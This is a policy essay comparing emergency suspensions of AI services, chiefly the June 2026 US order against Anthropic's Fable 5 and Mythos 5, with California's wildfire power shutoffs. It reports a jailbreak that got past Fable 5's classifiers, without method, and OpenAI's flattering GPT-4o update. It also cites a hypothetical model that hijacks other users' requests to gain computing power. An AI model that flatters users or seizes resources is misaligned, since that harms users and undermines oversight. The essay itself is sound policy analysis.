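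Character.AI's gradual withdrawal gave teenagers nearly four weeks to get used to losing companions that some of them talked to every day. Replika's users had no such period when their companions changed in 2023. But Character.AI's delay also let teenagers keep using a feature that the company had decided they should not have. Whether the delay was right depends on whether continuing for a month or stopping at once was more dangerous for a vulnerable teenager. A company that feared an immediate risk of suicide would find the delay hard to justify, unless it thought that an abrupt loss could itself cause a suicide.

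Providers also publish notice periods for retiring old models. Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o in February 2026. Such periods suit retirements because the old model does not become more dangerous while users prepare. They are far too long for a dangerous jailbreak, but they give some idea of how long a business needs to switch models. If 60 days is reasonable for a planned change, a business that loses a model overnight will probably need help or a fallback that behaves similarly.

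### Legal duties to give notice

The laws that come closest to requiring notice mostly require a company to tell the authorities or its business customers. They do not give ordinary users a right to be warned before an emergency suspension.

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that finds a high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must tell the authorities immediately. This comes close to a duty to announce a suspension, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by December 2026. They also cover systems for particular sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and not every general chatbot.

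Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has caused harm, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that suspends a model because it fears harm may therefore have nothing to report under this article.

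California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap because it does not require anyone to warn the state's Office of Emergency Services about an AI suspension. Developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office already receives warnings of power shutoffs, so it is well placed to pass on a warning about an AI suspension.

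Banks and insurers in the EU have stronger protection. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier must set notice periods if the service supports a critical or important function. The supplier must also report any development that could seriously affect its ability to provide the service, and the contract must allow for a transition to a replacement. If a European bank had relied on Fable 5 for such a function, the supplier would arguably have had to report the 1 pm call, and the bank could have expected to hear about it that afternoon. The contract could not have kept the model running, though, because the Commerce Secretary had warned of criminal and civil penalties for disobeying the order.

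Everyone else depends on the provider's terms. OpenAI has promised in its consumer terms to give advance notice and refund unused prepayments if it discontinues its services. Anthropic's commercial terms have allowed it to suspend access when the law prohibits it from providing the service, and have required it only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. These promises let the company decide what is reasonable in an emergency, when customers most need a definite commitment.

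### Whether a warning helps attackers

If a provider announces a suspension in advance, someone misusing the AI model could work faster, save the model's answers or move to another model before the provider can investigate. This is a reason to suspend a model without notice when the provider fears misuse.

In the invented example of a jailbreak that only one model could exploit, suspending that model for 30 days avoided an expected loss of $90 million, or $3 million a day. Two days' warning gives up $6 million of this benefit, but it also spares users two days of the suspension, which saves about $2.7 million in lost service and displaced risk. The warning is therefore easy to justify, because it is worthwhile if the chance to prepare reduces users' remaining losses by more than about $3.3 million. It becomes hard to justify if it makes attackers work three times as fast, because preparation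 would then have to save users more than $15 million, half of everything the suspension would have cost them.

A warning may not make attackers move much faster, because anyone with a working jailbreak knows the provider could fix it at any time and already has reason to hurry. The provider can also keep monitoring requests while the model stays on. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and a sudden rush of suspicious requests might help it find the people responsible. But these points matter little if a single successful request could cause the harm.

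The argument for keeping a planned suspension secret is weak when the danger is to the users themselves. Character.AI was trying to protect teenagers from its own product, so it had no attacker to tip off. The argument is also weak when an attack needs weeks of continuous access, because a few hours' warning would not give an attacker time to finish.

Where the argument does hold, a provider could still give confidential notice to a small number of critical users, such as hospitals and emergency services. California similarly tells public safety partners a day before everyone else, though it does not keep the news secret from the public. The provider would need to agree the terms beforehand, as PG&E's confidentiality agreements showed, and keep the list short. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic proposed giving 111 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model and later added about 50 more.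 According to Herrera and Nolan, officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A warning sent to the whole list might have reached the people the government was worried about.

Another solution is to publish the conditions for a suspension in advance without announcing the date. Some Californian utilities said they could not set or publish such conditions for power shutoffs. The CPUC required them to, so that customers and emergency services could plan, but left them free to depart from the published limits. If an AI provider did the same, a hospital could arrange a fallback months ahead, and an attacker would learn only that a severe jailbreak might end their access, which they could have guessed. But someone who wanted to disrupt the service could try to meet the conditions, for instance by publicising a jailbreak to force a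 suspension, which is another reason to have someone independent assess a jailbreak's severity.

An operator that cannot explain a suspension beforehand can explain it afterwards. The reports that Californian utilities file after each shutoff must also explain why any warnings failed. The US government set itself no deadline for explaining its order of June 2026. When the controls ended, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had "never explained" them. Officials may have had secrets to protect, but they could have published a summary that left those out and said what they feared, why it could not wait and what had changed by the end of the month. Businesses deciding whether to rely on the restored models would then have had some idea of how likely another such order was.

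## How much to switch off, and when to restore it

Warnings help people prepare for a suspension, but fewer people need to prepare if the operator can switch off only part of the service. Whether it can depends on what it set up before the emergency. A power utility can only isolate a stretch of line that has switches, so it has to install them before the storm. Similarly, an AI provider can only restrict particular users, topics or regions if its systems can already tell them apart.

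### Smaller power shutoffs

A local power line typically serves between a few hundred and a few thousand customers. If its only switch is at the start of the line, the utility has to cut off all of them to protect against wind at the far end. Suppose 2,000 customers share a line and 300 of them live on a windy ridge at the end. With a switch at the foot of the ridge, the utility can cut off those 300 and keep the power on for the other 1,700.

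The switch doesn't help a sheltered town on the far side of the ridge, because the town's electricity has to cross the ridge. That town needs a second line or a microgrid, a small local network that can run on its own generators. Hospitals may need one too during a long shutoff, according to *Public Safety Power Shutoff*, a brief from the electricity research institute EPRI.

San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) began using such switches about two years before the mass shutoffs of 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E’s blackouts were ‘not surgical by any stretch.’* (2019) reported that a couple of SDG&E's shutoffs affected only one or two customers, and that the utility had left its large transmission lines on. PG&E shut down nearly 100 transmission lines that October. These lines supply whole regions, so shutting them down can cut power to places far from the wind.

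For 2020, PG&E planned to add about 600 switching devices, along with new weather stations, microgrids and temporary generators, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Update*. Extra switches are of little use unless the company can tell which stretches of line are windy, and the weather stations provide that information. In a release carried by YubaNet (2020), PG&E said its shutoff of 7 to 10 September 2020 affected about 50% fewer customers than a comparable one would have in 2019. In another shutoff, switches and local generation kept the power on for about 12,000 customers, YubaNet reported.

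The 50% figure is PG&E's own estimate, and it depends on which storms the company considers comparable. Annual totals are no better as evidence, because a calm autumn also reduces them. Southern California Edison has added switches too, yet its shutoffs were larger from 2023 to 2025 than before, and the average number of days per shutoff operation has risen every year since 2021. Edison attributes this to extreme weather, which may be right, since switches reduce the number of people a given storm affects but not the severity of the storms.

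Smaller shutoffs can also become more frequent. A shutoff that harms 300 people needs a smaller reduction in fire risk to justify it than one that harms 2,000. Each shutoff may be the right decision, but the people on the ridge will lose power more often than they did when the company could only shut off the whole circuit.

### Cutting the power only when a fault occurs

Fast-trip settings avoid most of this problem by leaving the line on until something touches it. Protective equipment normally tolerates a brief fault, so a branch can brush a wire and fall away without causing an outage. On dangerous days the utility makes the equipment more sensitive, so that any fault cuts the power almost at once. PG&E tried this on about half of its high-risk area in 2021 and extended it to the whole area in 2022.

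*Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) compares the main ways PG&E prevents fires. Utilities usually protect their most dangerous lines first, so simply comparing protected lines with others is misleading. The researchers therefore trained a model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate each circuit's daily risk, and compared circuits and days with similar risks.

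| Measure | Reduction in fires started by vegetation touching lines | Main cost assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% on high-risk days (95% confidence interval 67% to 90%) | $150 million a year |
| Extra tree clearance | 48% on high-risk days (3% to 73%) | $250,000 a mile, with the benefit fading over ten years |
| Preventive shutoff | Assumed to be 100% while the power is off | $100 million a year |
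| Burying the line | Assumed to be 100% | $3 million a mile, lasting 40 years |

Fast-trip settings were the cheapest way to save a building from fire. The costs in the table exclude customers' outage costs, which the researchers estimated separately. Their assumptions imply a cost of about $14 for each hour a customer is without power, or roughly $80 million a year for 6 million customer-hours. Adding PG&E's $150 million gives $230 million a year for about 25,000 miles of high-risk line, while the same amount would bury fewer than 80 miles.

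Fast-trip settings still leave about 18% of the risk. Warner and colleagues suggest adding preventive shutoffs on the most dangerous days, and estimate that the combination costs less per building saved than burying lines. With both in use, PG&E could be as safe as it expected to be after burying 10,000 miles of line, while burying few or none and saving about $30 billion. The study counted only buildings, not deaths or smoke. It also had to compare fast-trip years with earlier years, because from 2022 PG&E used the settings across its whole high-risk area, leaving no similar lines without them.

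PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* reports a smaller effect, with 65% fewer fires in 2024 than the 2018–2020 average on lines using the settings in dangerous conditions. A newer analysis, *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas*, found that adding a monitoring device called Gridscope cut fires by a further 48% while fast-trip settings were on, and shortened outages. Its authors worked with the company that sells the device, so an independent test would be useful. They also found that burying PG&E's highest-risk lines reduced the danger most and returned $1.40 in benefits for each dollar spent, so burying lines can be worthwhile there even if it is a poor general policy.

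Making the lines safer also caused frequent outages. RCRC, which represents California's rural counties, counted about 600 fast-trip outages in 2021, affecting about 650,000 customers. In the first eight months of 2022 there were 1,413, affecting 1.27 million customers, including 27,625 medical baseline customers, as well as 47 hospitals and 948 schools. The average outage affected fewer customers in 2022, about 900 compared with 1,080 the year before.

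The CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, called PG&E's handling of the settings "extremely concerning" in a letter quoted by Lookout Santa Cruz, and ordered monthly reports. PG&E said in a release that it had shortened the average outage by 40% during the 2021 trial by adjusting the equipment and restoring power more efficiently. But it can't warn customers before these outages, because nobody can predict when a branch will fall.

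In July 2022, local energy providers and rural counties asked the CPUC to write rules for fast-trip settings, and the three large utilities opposed the request. The CPUC held a workshop but closed the wider proceeding on shutoffs in December 2024. A year later, its staff wrote that formal guidance on the settings had been limited (CPUC 2025). Utilities must explain each planned shutoff in detail, but few rules cover fast-trip outages, which come without warning. AI providers could end up in a similar position if regulators focus on full suspensions and ignore the much more common blocking of individual requests.

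### From one request to the whole model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early range of partial measures for AI. It grouped them into limits on who can use the model, how often they can use it, what it can do, and what they may use it for, with shutdown as the last group. Providers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical case, a company limits how many requests customers can send each hour but exempts emergency services and energy companies. It lifts the limit several months later, after finding the people who misused the model.

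*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discussed the same range and stressed that it needs supporting systems, including thresholds and continuous monitoring. Between them, AI providers have since taken most of the steps in that range.

| Measure | What users lose | What the provider needs beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one kind of request | Answers on that topic | A classifier that recognises the topic | Filters for malicious code |
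| Use a fallback model | The better model's answers on that topic | A second model with spare capacity | Fable 5 passing requests to Opus 4.8 |
| Limit access to vetted users | Everything, for everyone else | A list of users it has checked | Mythos 5 from 26 June 2026 |
| Block a region | Everything, for people there | A way to tell where users are | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
| Roll back | The newest version | An earlier version that still runs | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
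| Shut down fully | The whole model | Only the ability to turn it off | Fable 5, 12 June 2026 |

The last row explains why a hurried operator may end up with the widest measure. Every narrower one needs some preparation.

The order in the table is approximate, because the measure that affects the most people isn't always the most harmful. A rollback can change the service for hundreds of millions of people without removing much of it for any of them, while a regional block affects fewer people but cuts them off completely.

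Narrow measures can also fail. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to break through a company's filters. The company considers keeping trusted customers connected, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Rolling back to an earlier version only helps if that version lacks the fault. In a third case, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and the company shuts it down without restoring an earlier version, which might behave the same way.

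### Rolling back GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering. The model agreed with users too readily and could encourage their doubts, anger or impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's account, some of its expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

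OpenAI first tried a narrower fix. Late on 27 April it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid disrupting the service.

The rollback was easy to justify. People had been using the previous version until a few days earlier, so C, the loss to users, was close to zero. Even a small risk to someone in a mental health crisis would outweigh that. The rollback was only partly pre-emptive, since users had already received the flattering answers, but OpenAI didn't wait for proof that anyone had been seriously harmed.

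A rollback gets harder with time. After six months, companies would have adjusted their products to the new version, and some users would have grown attached to it. OpenAI might also have reassigned the computers that ran the old one. A provider that wants to be able to roll back has to keep the previous version running for a while after each release and test that it can still handle all the traffic.

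### Why everyone lost Fable 5

The government's order of 12 June 2026 covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users those were. It knew roughly where people were connecting from, but blocking foreign addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order also covered. Blocking particular topics would not have helped, because the order restricted who could use the model, whatever they asked it. Anthropic could have asked every user for a passport, but nobody could have set up such a system in an afternoon.

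For most users the result resembled a rollback. They lost access to a three-day-old model and went back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

The government could have written its order so that Anthropic could carry it out more narrowly. Officials feared military intelligence users in a few countries and had just learned of a jailbreak involving software vulnerabilities. They could have told the company to block those countries and send all security work to Opus 4.8 until experts had examined the jailbreak. Most people would have kept Fable 5 for everything else.

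The objection to that plan is that an intelligence agency can easily hide its location, and a jailbreak that fools one classifier may also fool the filter meant to redirect the request. This objection is reasonable for the first few days. But it would also apply to an order limited to foreigners, since an agency that can hide its location can probably obtain an American's account.

Providers could avoid a repeat by checking identities in advance, but they would have to collect and store passports from millions of people, most of whom use the model for harmless things, and thieves might steal them. People without documents would lose access. Checks make more sense if they cover only the most dangerous abilities, and Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. That group was also the easiest to reconnect, because the government could approve whole organisations without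 checking each person's nationality.

### The safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers

Fable 5's main protection against hackers is a classifier that stops individual requests while the model stays on, so it works more like a fast-trip setting than a shutoff. Anthropic designed it to stop clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. As a safety margin, it also stops some requests that are probably harmless.

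Tree trimming near power lines works on the same principle. California requires four feet of clearance in high-risk areas, and PG&E's additional programme removed everything within twelve. Most branches in the extra eight feet would never have touched a wire, but the remaining branches now have further to grow or sway before they reach one. Similarly, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier is still some way from anything dangerous.

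The drawback is that the classifier blocks many legitimate requests. Before the suspension, it or another safeguard passed users to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. If these sessions were spread evenly across users, someone who opened five sessions a day would have met the fallback about once every four days at most, but a security engineer would have met it far more often than a novelist. The fallback limits the harm of each mistake, because the user still gets a slightly weaker answer and a notice explaining the change. Without Opus 4.8 as a fallback, Anthropic could hardly have justified such a wide margin.

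The new classifier in July wrongly flagged more requests from programmers than before. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, though it promised to reduce these errors over time. The figure matters because small daily losses for every programmer could eventually exceed the losses from the suspension itself.

A wide margin also has the drawback of giving researchers more safeguards to break through. If a model refuses thousands of harmless requests as well as the dangerous ones, most bypasses will reveal nothing of value to an attacker, yet headlines about them will look the same as headlines about dangerous bypasses. Anthropic believes this happened in June, when Amazon's technique reached behaviour that Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution. A provider with a wide margin should therefore tell officials before release which refusals are only precautionary, so that they can judge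 a reported bypass quickly.

### Switching the power back on

When the wind drops, PG&E's meteorologists first declare an all-clear for an area. YubaNet lists the steps that follow:

1. Crews inspect the lines on foot, from vehicles and from the air.
2. They isolate any damaged section and repair it, so that the rest of the network can come back first.
3. The control centre restores the power.
4. The company tells customers that it is back.

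In October 2019, PG&E aimed to restore power within 48 hours. Batjer demanded 12 hours and smaller outages, according to Associated Press' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019). The following May, the regulator adopted a rule less strict than Batjer's demand, requiring utilities to restore service as soon as possible, and within 24 hours of the end of the shutoff unless that would be unsafe (CPUC, 2020).

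PG&E adopted a target of restoring power to nearly all customers within 12 daylight hours, which can take much longer than the similar-sounding target Batjer had asked for. Northern California has about 11 hours of daylight in late October. If the all-clear came at sunset, the company could finish on the second morning, about 38 hours later, and still meet its target. It would have broken the regulator's 24-hour rule unless it could show that restoring power faster was unsafe. Counting only daylight hours makes sense because crews struggle to spot a cracked insulator from a helicopter at night.

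PG&E has performed well in ordinary storms. After a shutoff in December 2024, it reported that it restored power to every customer within 24 hours of the all-clear, taking 3.3 hours on average (PG&E, 2024). A severe windstorm in January 2021 shows why the rule needs its exception. Crews found 423 cases of damage or hazard on the lines, and PG&E missed the deadline for five circuits serving about 2,400 customers because some equipment had to be completely rebuilt (PG&E, 2021). Switching those circuits on in time to meet the deadline could have started the fires the shutoff was meant to prevent.

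All these times are counted from when the weather clears. A customer who waits two days for the wind to drop and three hours for the crew is without power for 51 hours, but the company can report a restoration time of three hours.

### The terms on which AI services returned

The Italian regulator gave OpenAI a public list of conditions on 12 April 2023, twelve days after ChatGPT went offline in Italy. The regulator would lift its order if, by the end of the month, OpenAI explained how it used people's data, let users and non-users object to that use, and asked Italians their age. OpenAI also had until 15 May to begin a public information campaign, until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification, and until 30 September to put the plan into effect.

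ChatGPT returned on 28 April with most of the age verification work unfinished. That was a sensible compromise if the regulator thought the remaining risk was tolerable for a few months, but it is then unclear why the risk had justified an immediate halt in March.

The terms for Fable 5 were less clear, and nobody published them in advance. The model came back with a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger is smaller than that figure suggests, because Anthropic expects any answer that slips through to lack the detail an attacker would need, and 100 similar attempts from one account should attract attention.

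Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to actively look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

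Only the classifier dealt with the reported jailbreak. The promises may make later models safer, but they barely changed the danger from Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July. A government that holds back a working service until its owner makes such promises is using the suspension as a bargaining tool, even if every promise is worthwhile. Italy's conditions, by contrast, all concerned the data and age problems that had led to its order.

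A published list lets customers follow progress and estimate when the suspension will end. It doesn't guarantee a faster return, since the two returns took similar lengths of time, 28 days in Italy and about 19 for Fable 5.

Both of Anthropic's models also came back in stages. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who they were. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly restored limited internal use of a long-running model, which works on a task for long periods without supervision. A staged return lets a provider look for new problems while few people are exposed to them. But attackers may wait for the public version, so a trial without incidents is little evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

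### Ending a suspension when no storm passes

Southern California Edison started a power shutoff programme because of bark beetles and ended it in August 2005, once crews had cleared the dead trees, according to CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021). The condition for ending the programme was clear and didn't depend on the wind, and anyone could check it by looking for the dead trees.

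An AI suspension can end the same way if the operator names the fault at the start and says how it will test the repair. For a jailbreak, the repair might pass if outside experts fail to reproduce the technique, or close variants, in an agreed number of attempts. If the operator chooses the test later, the standard can drift from stopping that technique to stopping every jailbreak, which is probably impossible.

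A second problem with waiting for a fix is that the reason for a suspension can disappear before the fix arrives. In the invented jailbreak example, suspending a model that nobody can replace avoids $3 million of expected loss a day and costs about $1.3 million. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model on the tenth day. The suspension now avoids only about $670,000 a day, while costing users and others about $830,000. It now does more harm than good, though the suspended model has not changed. Someone has to review the suspension regularly to notice this.

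An expiry date forces a review, but the danger may last longer than the suspension. Attackers can wait for the date, and a model with a proven and serious flaw shouldn't return just because two weeks have passed. The date works better as a deadline for a new decision, with the service returning unless whoever wants to extend the suspension can justify it. California's 24-hour rule for power shutoffs works roughly like this. Once the storm is over, the utility must restore power or show that doing so would be unsafe.

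O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that is "demonstrably capable of producing catastrophic failure". One of their options is to keep it offline until an independent review approves its return. They point to the vaccine trials that drug companies paused in 2020 after participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and could recommend restarting, staying paused, or restarting slowly with more tests, and regulators then reviewed its advice.

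The two approaches can be combined if the burden of proof depends on the evidence. While a danger is only suspected, those who want to keep the service off should have to justify each extension. Once tests have shown that the model has a catastrophic ability other models lack, the provider should have to prove that it has fixed the problem. Contracts need to allow for these suspensions. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to include exceptions in their uptime guarantees, since a company that owes its customers money for every lost hour has a reason to restore a dangerous model early.

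A seven-day limit on the June order would have required the government to renew it on 19 June and again on 26 June. The government might well have justified the first renewal, while experts were still examining the jailbreak. By the second, it would have had to answer Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things.

A serious difficulty with putting the burden of proof on the government is that the provider holds most of the evidence. A company could delay outside tests until the deadline passed and get its model back because nobody had been able to prove anything. The rule would therefore need to count time toward the deadline only while the provider gives independent testers the access they ask for.

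## Who may order an AI service to stop

Deadlines and burdens of proof only help if somebody has the authority to apply them. That could be the company that runs the service, a regulator following a statutory procedure, or a government using emergency powers. The company knows its own model best and can switch it off in minutes, but it loses revenue when it does. A regulator has less at stake but needs time to gather evidence and hear the company's side. A government with emergency powers can act within hours, relying partly on secret intelligence, but the suspension may be over before anyone can review the reasons for it.

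### Why California lets the utility decide

In California, the utility decides whether to cut the power, and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews the decision afterwards. The utility decides because it knows its own equipment best and because the weather can change faster than a regulator could hold a hearing. This also means the utility can't blame a fire on officials who refused it permission to cut the power.

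However, the utility may cut the power to protect itself from liability, and the review comes late. The CPUC did not rule on the autumn 2019 shutoffs until June 2021, after another full season of shutoffs. A penalty that late may improve future shutoffs, but it does not help someone whose oxygen machine has already stopped.

The same arrangement would work less well for AI. Reviewing shutoffs makes sense if utilities are tempted to cut the power too readily. An AI provider is more likely to leave a dangerous model on, and a regulator that reviewed only suspensions would miss that mistake. So providers would also have to report serious jailbreaks when they decided not to suspend, much as California's utilities report cancelled shutoffs.

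### What the letter of 12 June said

The US government used an "is informed" letter to take the decision about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from Anthropic. Such a letter is a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent these letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

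The letter formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access. The definition of a foreign national excluded permanent residents, so a German engineer with a green card could legally have kept using Fable 5, while a colleague on a work visa could not.

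Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

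Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why a rule about a few countries justified controls on people from every foreign country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners.

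The procedure also made it easier to stop the service than to permit it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore impose the requirement alone, but an ordinary application for an exception would also have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

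### Whether using a model is an export

Export law controls the release of technology to foreigners. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers, but the model stays on the provider's servers. The order was lawful only if this exchange counts as releasing technology.

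The Commerce Department's past positions suggest that export controls don't cover remote access to software. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside the controls if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which also suggests that they didn't already cover it.

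The department could respond that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models, so access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

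A better argument for the government is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this could include information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. It would not include a recipe or a translated letter, so to justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The government did not try to show this in its letter, which named the two models but did not mention particular kinds of answer.

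Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's position was. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought it was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. The critics have the better argument on the published text, but no court has ruled on it.

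Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the United States on 23 June, seeking a ruling. It depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the suit once the models were back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

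A suspension of 19 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was legal. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in the year, and a judge did not strike down the designation until August.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company.

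Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls, partly because Anthropic had been giving more organisations access to Mythos.

The best argument for acting this way is that a government can reverse a suspension but not the theft of a dangerous capability. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless puts the case as an export lawyer, which is to stop the export first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". This is reasonable for the first few days of an emergency, but less persuasive as a defence of the whole process, because the government never set a date or a forum for judging the technical merits.

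Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said little in public about the danger itself. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In a September interview, he said he trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Both remarks are about Anthropic's cooperation, and he did not explain in either what a foreign intelligence service could have done with Fable 5 in June that it could not do in July.

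According to a reporter's post reproduced on the site Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that a ban on foreign use meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." This second-hand account of a private call suggests that Lutnick meant to withdraw the models from everyone. If it is accurate, the government used a law about foreigners to take a product away from Americans, which it had no clear legal power to do.

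Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. But people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies in the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before release. Officials may have changed their minds when they saw Amazon's findings, which would be a good reason to act. However, the government has not published any assessment made between the release and the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

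### Amazon's part

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold access to its models. Amazon's researchers first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. According to two sources who spoke to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought it up on a call he had arranged with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

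A source quoted by Politico gave a slightly different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

As an investor, Amazon has good reason not to damage a company it partly owns, so its warning is more credible than a competitor's. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and its cloud customers would suffer if attackers used Fable 5 against them. Because of such interests, the company that reports a danger shouldn't also be the main judge of how serious it is, though they don't show that Amazon acted in bad faith. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to do more than investigate.

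The order may also discourage companies from reporting flaws. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model now knows that mentioning it to an official could get the model taken offline worldwide. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government for the same reason.

### Anthropic's position and the critics

On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic itself had asked Congress to give the government the power to stop a model. Its proposal would require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Those risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development. The proposal would cover only models above a certain size, from companies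 that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

Amodei wrote that same month that any decision to block a model should take account of a third party's assessment, and that the law should guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observed that the June order came close to meeting part of this description, since it concerned cybersecurity and followed a warning from an outside company. But a report from a business partner is not an independent assessment, and a private letter with no stated evidence did not provide the process Anthropic had wanted, one that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

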